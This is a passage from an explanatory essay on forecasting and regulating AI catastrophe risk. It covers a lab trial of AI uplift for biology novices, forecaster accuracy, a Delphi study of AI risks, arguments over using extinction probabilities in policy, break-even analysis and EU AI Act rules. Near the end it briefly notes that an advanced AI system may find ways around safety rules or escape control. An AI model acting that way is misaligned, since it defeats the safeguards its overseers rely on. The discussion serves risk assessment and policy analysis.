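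A trial's *statistical power* is its chance of detecting a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of showing a significant difference. If AI had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, and 153 people would have been enough to detect that difference.

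So the trial is good evidence against a very large effect but does little to rule out a modest one. Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in one model and estimated that AI raises the chance of completing the core tasks by a factor of 1.32, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35. People with AI also got further on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. The researchers designed the combined analysis after the trial because few people had finished the tasks, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. But it is more useful for estimating risk than knowing only that the difference was not significant.

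For example, the earlier formula for expected deaths from bioterrorism used an invented AI effect of 10 percentage points and gave 1,000 deaths a year. Multiplying the trial's 6.6% by 1.32 raises it by about 2 points. Using that as the AI effect, with the other invented values unchanged, gives about 210 deaths a year, with a range from 200 fewer than without AI to 890 more.

The trial did not cover the rest of the path to an epidemic, including obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps into one process. It also did not measure how much AI helps trained scientists, and the models it tested are now more than a year old. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that AI helped beginners much more with work done entirely on a computer. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling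 cells is easier to learn by watching.

### What forecasters expected from the trial

The 77 people in the institute's later survey had predicted the trial's result before they saw it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report these median predictions of the share of people who would complete all three core tasks. The last column is the second figure divided by the first.

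| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI | Implied effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | × 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | × 1.3 |
| Everyone | 12% | 27% | × 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | × 0.79 |

The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many people would succeed. If the true rate with AI had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. But the 2.3-fold effect they expected is just inside the trial's interval, so the trial doesn't rule it out.

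The superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates, and the virologists were furthest away. But accuracy on success rates does not guarantee accuracy on the effect of AI, which matters more for risk. The order may be reversed there, since the virologists' 1.3 is close to the combined estimate of 1.32. This could be luck, because there were only 17 virologists. Their 1.3 is also a ratio of two medians, which may not match what any of them believed.

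After learning the result, 65 of the 77 forecasters reconsidered the risk of a major outbreak in 2028. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change seems right for an imprecise measurement of one link. If a repeat had a much more worrying result, with 25% of people succeeding with AI and 5% without it, the forecasters' median estimate would rise only moderately, to 0.7%.

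The forecasters differed from one another by far more than any of these changes. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference.

### The expert panel and the Millennium Prize Problems

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel every month to track how forecasts change. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's first three surveys, which covered 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organizations. One question concerned the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous math problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Mathematicians had solved only one by then. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve another, or substantially help to solve it, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%,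 and another quarter put it below 30%.

It happened about a year later. In September 2026, OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, an AI-generated proof that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that is another of the seven problems. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day.

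A forecast of 60% for something that happens gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16, but the score does not depend on when the event happens. If the yearly chance had been constant over fifteen years, 60% by 2040 would mean about 6% in the first year. Anyone who expected AI to keep improving should have put even less on the first year and more on the later ones. The early date is also stronger evidence about which experts were right. A solution at some point before 2040 would favor a forecast of 81% over one of 30% by 2.7 to 1, while a solution in the first year favors it by about 4.5 to 1, assuming a constant yearly chance.

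The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, in a survey from April and May 2026, the panel's experts and superforecasters both expected AI to have a larger impact on society by 2040 than they had nine months earlier. Participants were also asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

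Forecasters underestimated what AI could do on tests and in mathematics in the 2022 tournament, the virology survey and the Millennium question. In the novice trial, they overestimated what people could do with AI's help. An analyst who raised every AI forecast because of the first three errors would have made the fourth forecast less accurate.

### The 272-expert Delphi study

Some of the highest recent estimates come from Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2025 they ran a three-round Delphi study in which 272 experts estimated the chance that each of 24 kinds of AI risk would cause a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no additional measures. For 18 of the 24, the average estimate was at least 10%. The highest was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Five risks stayed above 10%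 even with practical precautions, and none fell to 5% or below.

These figures are much higher than the 3% chance of extinction by 2100 that the tournament's experts gave, but they are for a very different outcome. In the Delphi study, a catastrophe could be more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to something intangible, such as democracy. By the figure Carlsmith uses, Hurricane Katrina cost roughly $170 billion, so it would have counted. An expert could consistently give a 20% chance of a loss that size and a negligible chance of extinction.

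The 24 estimates also can't be combined as if they were separate. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%. But an AI-designed pathogen could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Another category, competition between AI developers, is more a cause of other harms than a harm itself.

Saeri and colleagues say that the percentages summarize what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. They also warm that small changes in the definitions could move a risk across the 10% threshold. The study's main purpose was to rank the risks, which only requires the experts' answers to be right relative to one another. Even the ranking is uncertain near the top, where the 95% intervals for dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%) and competition between developers (12.0% to 21.6%) overlap.

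The five years end in late 2030. Deaths and financial losses could settle some of the forecasts by then, although someone would have to judge how much of the harm AI had caused. It is less clear what evidence would show whether damage to democracy had reached a catastrophic level.

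## Should estimates of unprecedented catastrophes guide policy?

Governments have to decide what to do about AI long before anyone can score a forecast of human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that such forecasts should play no part in the decision. They accept that people can give probabilities for one-off events, and they don't mind academics or companies doing so. They object to using the figures to justify public policy, and their argument has three premises:

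1. A government that relies on a probability to impose costs on people must be able to justify it by past frequencies, by a theory, or by the forecaster's proven skill.
2. For extinction caused by AI, none of these exists.
3. The probability is therefore a guess, and stating a guess as a number gives it authority it has not earned.

### The burden of proof

If someone announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, a government would ask for evidence before acting. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government owes the public evidence too when it relies on a forecast about AI, because a liberal state should not limit people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The duty is greater when a policy's burdens are heavy and fall more on some people than others. Restricting the open release of AI models, for example, would mainly hurt the people and companies who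 benefit from openly released models.

The best reply is that a government relies on a probability even if it refuses to state one. Whatever it does, it acts as though the risk were above or below some level, like the firm deciding whether to pay to prevent a breach. Leaving AI unrestricted also imposes a risk on people who could reasonably reject that risk. In aviation and nuclear power, companies bear the burden of proving to regulators that their designs are safe.

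Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of argument on people who want restrictions, because those people are using high estimates to limit freedom. That is a defensible political principle, but it doesn't establish how large the risk is. They also go beyond it when they write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to *increase* existential risk. This is a directional claim about the same unprecedented event, so critics can fairly ask what frequency, theory or track record supports it.

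In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject the idea that it is something like a separate, superintelligent species. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. A reader who accepts the comparison has some reason to think extinction unlikely. But the comparison is a choice of reference class, and their earlier essay argues that no reference class is close enough to support an estimate.

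### Frequencies, theories and track records

The second premise is easiest to defend for past frequencies. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a spectrum of how well past cases predict new ones. Past coin tosses are a very good guide to the next one. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data used, which is good enough for setting premiums. A country leaving the euro would have no exact precedent, but countries have withdrawn from other agreements. Human extinction from AI is much further along the spectrum, because we can't learn from extinct animals or the industrial revolution whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The 8,000-fold spread among the reference classes considered earlier supports this.

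A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Scientists have never directly observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the skies for long enough to ruin agriculture. AI risk depends on technological progress and on how people govern it, and no comparable theory covers either. Researchers can measure some steps in a scenario model, such as how much AI helps beginners in a laboratory, but they can infer little from those measurements about losing control of a superintelligent system.

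A good record of predicting elections may not show any skill at predicting extinction, and nobody can wait for the result to find out. Narayanan and Kapoor add that scores barely penalize a forecaster for exaggerating rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. A judge would need about a trillion forecasts from each to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would get the better Brier score. With a logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the judge would need about 100 million.

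Those numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters are answering different questions. If they answered the same ones, luck would affect both almost equally. By a rough calculation, about 80,000 questions would then be enough under the Brier score, and only the 800 or so with true probabilities below 1% would matter. Large exaggerations take even fewer questions to detect. By the 3/n rule, if none of 300 independent events happens, a forecaster who gave each a 1% chance has probably exaggerated. So a judge can detect exaggerated tail risks, given a few hundred comparable questions. The premise still holds for AI extinction because there are no comparable questions, not because of the arithmetic.

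*Reciprocal scoring* avoids the wait for outcomes by rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's answers. It has worked as well as ordinary scoring in some tests, including one on the effects of COVID-19 policies. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it helps with forecasting AI extinction, because forecasters with little evidence can score well by staying close to the published medians from earlier tournaments. Their answers may then converge without becoming more accurate.

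### What a stated number adds

Narayanan and Kapoor's third premise is that numbers make guesses look like knowledge. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it too close to zero to distinguish on a chart. The participants' written reasons contained speculation anyone might offer and almost no quantitative models. Policymakers may then turn the numbers back into vague impressions. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for example, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the risk at only 15%.

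The Khan example also shows that numbers can reveal the size of a disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor object that 15% is about a thousand times too high for a techno-optimist, which puts their own limit at around 0.015%. If Khan had only called herself an optimist, nobody would have known how far apart their views were. Words like "negligible" and "urgent" also carry authority, and they are harder to challenge than numbers. A forecaster who wants to show how limited the evidence is can give a range, or use measures such as Belief and Plausibility.

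When someone states their beliefs as numbers, other people can also check whether those beliefs are consistent. Suppose a skeptic puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1 in a million. She says she would raise this to 1 in 1,000 if an AI-assisted attack shut down the US power grid for a day, and she gives such an attack a 1% chance. These figures can't all be right, because 1% of 1 in 1,000 is 1 in 100,000, which is already ten times her overall estimate.

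A series of forecasts can also show how opinion changes. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the combined probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February 2022, when some commentators were still writing that there would be no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. Defenders of forecasting also hope to learn whose view of AI to trust by seeing who is repeatedly surprised. So far this has not helped much with estimates of extinction risk, because forecasters' accuracy on the tournament's short-run questions was almost unrelated to their long-run estimates.

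Defenders' other main reply is that unreliable evidence undermines confident low estimates as much as high ones. Narayanan and Kapoor list reasons why forecasts may be too high, such as that people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that people worried about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. They find the reasons for underestimation less persuasive and leave them out, because high estimates are the ones people use to justify restrictions. But a very low estimate requires strong evidence. If there is even a 1 in 20 chance that the concerned group's 20% is right, the overall risk is at least 1%.

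That reply has a weakness, because the 1 in 20 is also a guess. Anyone can produce an alarming total by imagining an extreme view and giving it a little weight. The reply is a good reason not to treat the risk as zero, but a government can't use it to decide how much to spend.

### Deciding with a rough magnitude

Often a government needs to know only whether an estimate is above or below a certain level. *Break-even analysis* finds that level. If a precaution costs C and the loss it guards against is L, the precaution is worth its cost when it reduces the probability of the loss by more than C/L. For a precaution that costs $1 billion and a loss of $4 trillion, it must reduce that probability by more than 1/4,000, or 0.025 percentage points.

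The relevant quantity is how much a policy changes the probability of a catastrophe, not the total probability. If astronomers were certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the total risk of an impact would be close to zero, but they would still need to look for asteroids. Forecasts of extinction from AI have the same problem, because they usually include the precautions the forecaster expects people to take. Even a reliable forecast would not show how much a particular law would change the risk.

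A precaution that removes a share s of the risk is worth its cost when the risk without it is above C/(sL). With the same cost and loss, the threshold is 0.25% for a precaution that removes a tenth of the risk. The table applies this formula to the earlier estimates of the ten-year risk of nuclear terrorism, assuming an attack would cost $4 trillion.

| Estimate | Ten-year risk | Expected benefit of removing a tenth of it | Worth $1 billion? |
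|---|---|---|---|
| Bunn | 29% | $116 billion | Yes |
| Bunn, with two inputs halved | 8% | $32 billion | Yes |
| Mueller, 1 in 2 per barrier, six attempts | 1 in 175,000 | $2.3 million | No |

Whether the risk is 29% or 8% does not affect the decision, which is why Bunn could say that a far smaller risk would still justify action. The disagreement between Bunn and Mueller matters because their estimates are on opposite sides of the break-even point. Break-even analysis can't settle who is right, but it can show how much weight Bunn's view needs to justify the spending. A government should pay if it gives the 8% figure at least a 1 in 32 chance of being right, even if it otherwise agrees with Mueller. People may find it easier to agree on whether Bunn deserves that much weight than on the risk itself, though it is still a matter of judgment.

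Passing the test shows only that a precaution is better than doing nothing. Another use of the $1 billion might save more.

The method also gives strange results when the loss is enormous. Some people count extinction as an almost unlimited loss because it would prevent all future people from existing. The break-even value then falls almost to zero, and nearly any precaution appears justified. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence makes it rational to believe, since the reward would be infinite. They point out that the problem remains even when the loss is finite. With billions of lives at stake, a 1% risk could seem to justify stopping AI development altogether.

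A precaution can have risks of its own, however, and a larger loss magnifies those as well. If a precaution lowers the probability of the loss by a through one route and raises it by b through another, it pays only if

(a − b) × L > C

Restricting a model that finds security flaws, for example, might keep it from both attackers and defenders. Suppose the restriction costs $1 billion and lowers the probability of a $4 trillion loss by 0.1 percentage points by hindering attackers, but raises that probability by 0.08 points by slowing repairs. The first effect alone would be worth $4 billion, but the net reduction of 0.02 points is worth only $800 million, which is less than the restriction costs. If slower repairs instead raised the probability by 0.12 points, the restriction would increase the risk, and a larger potential loss would strengthen the case against it.

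If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions would raise existential risk, even the highest stakes would not justify restrictions. But this conclusion depends on whether restrictions raise or lower the risk on balance, and Narayanan and Kapoor need evidence for their answer as much as their opponents do.

One recommendation is to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. A government could start with those. But a policy cheap enough to be worthwhile at a negligible risk may be far too weak if the risk is 10%, so it makes sense to also check how a policy would perform at the high end of the range.

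### When a better estimate is worth paying for

More research is worth its cost only if it could change the decision. Take the same $1 billion precaution and $4 trillion loss, and suppose there are two possibilities:

| Cut in the probability of the loss | Chance that this is the true effect | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 20% | $4 billion |
| 0.001 percentage points | 80% | $40 million |

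The average benefit is $832 million, so without more information the government should not buy the precaution. If a study could reveal the true effect, the government would buy only in the first case, for an expected gain of 20% × $3 billion, or $600 million, which is the most it should pay for the study. A study that was right only 80% of the time would be worth about $330 million. If both possible effects were above 0.025 points, the study would be worth nothing for this decision, however much it narrowed the range.

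If the precaution is a good one, delay also means going without its protection for every year that the government spends studying it.

This suggests being selective about research on AI risk. Even the adversarial collaboration's best question would probably bring the two sides only slightly closer, and the laboratory trial moved forecasters' median estimate of an outbreak by a tenth of a percentage point. Neither change matters to a government unless its break-even value is close to the current estimate. Finding out whether a particular precaution works will often be more useful than another survey about the total risk.

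### What the European Union asks of AI companies

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can show they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission released on 10 July 2025, according to CSET, the Georgetown centre that published Lohn's brief. Under the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company must write scenarios for each systemic risk, model it, and estimate the probability and severity of harm.

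The estimate can be in numbers or words. A company can give a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros, rate the probability "unlikely" and the impact "high", or use a single word such as "moderate".

Each company also proposes its own rule for deciding which risks are acceptable. For the main risks, it must define tiers based on what a model can do, and it may add risk estimates. It must include a safety margin that reflects, among other things, how accurate similar past assessments were. A company that finds the risk unacceptable can't go ahead until it has reduced that risk. The company must also estimate when its models will reach the next tier, and may use probability distributions and forecasts made jointly with other companies. Narayanan and Kapoor accept such forecasts of what AI will be able to do, as long as the outcome is well defined. The rules don't require a company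 to state a probability of human extinction.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models by evaluating them, restricting access to the market, and fining companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of the most advanced models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

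More access won't by itself make the companies' estimates comparable. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that companies assess biological risk with different methods, baselines and reporting formats. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) notes that companies also decide what "safe" means, which test results count as conclusive and when to stop testing, without having to disclose that they made these choices. It proposes a public classification of such choices, which would make them visible without dictating them.

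### Company thresholds and the Berkeley proposal

Many AI companies publish thresholds at which they promise stronger safeguards. The researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who wrote *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* reviewed the ones for cyberattacks in January 2026. Most were verbal, with phrases such as "meaningful uplift" and "sufficient uplift" that the companies did not define. A few included numbers:

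| Company | Numerical element |
|---|---|
| Magic | The cost of finding unknown software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure falls at least tenfold for a malicious expert |
| Meta | AI finds and exploits flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find |
| OpenAI (early version, since dropped) | AI more than doubles productivity on key cyber tasks |
| xAI | An event causes more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage |

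The first three of these measure what a model can do, and the fourth measures the size of a disaster but sets no minimum likelihood for it, so none of them is a probability.

The Berkeley researchers also criticize companies for comparing each new model with earlier AI instead of with a world without AI. Suppose each model raises the risk by 20% over the one before, and a company acts only if a new model doubles the risk from the previous one. After ten models the risk is 6.2 times as high, but the company has never had to act.

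They recommend quantitative thresholds based on Bayesian networks and illustrate the approach with phishing, but do not propose a specific limit. They also object to yes-or-no cut-offs, because a system just below the line may be almost as dangerous as one just above it. Probabilities describe that better, but a company still needs a cut-off to decide whether to release a model. The cut-off must also specify which number it applies to, such as the best estimate or the upper end of the interval. If the limit is a 1% chance of a disaster, and a company's estimate is 0.5% with a 90% interval from 0.01% to 5%, the best estimate is within the limit but the upper end is above it.

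### Fixed requirements alongside modelled risk

A regulator can avoid some of these difficulties with requirements that apply however unlikely the accident is. Touzet and colleagues found that the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, financial and submarine sectors all combine fixed requirements with estimates of probability. An airliner must be able to climb safely if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off. Banks estimate their likely losses, but regulators also make them show that they could survive a severe recession. The US Navy's submarine safety program excludes probabilistic assessments from certification because nobody can verify them, a reason close to Narayanan and Kapoor's objection. Submarine engineers still use these methods for new technologies that have no track record, such as lithium-ion batteries.

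Touzet and colleagues want a similar mix for AI, in which developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance. They think the probability of the most severe harms must be zero, so they want developers to prove that a system can't cause them.

Nobody can supply such proofs for today's most advanced systems, as Touzet and colleagues acknowledge. A general-purpose system can fail in too many ways for anyone to list, it may find ways around a safety rule, and researchers can't directly test a catastrophic loss of control. Even a proof would not make the probability exactly zero, because the proof might be wrong, as Ord and colleagues showed. Regulators could already set simpler requirements, such as making a company show in a drill that it can withdraw a model within an hour. This would not require an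 estimate of extinction risk, although someone would still have to judge which emergencies are worth preparing for.

Policymakers also need a limit to compare modelled risks with. Aviation regulators use the principle that a company should keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, which amounts to a break-even test weighted toward safety. Touzet and colleagues leave the limit for AI to democratic deliberation, because better modelling can't determine how much risk a society should accept.
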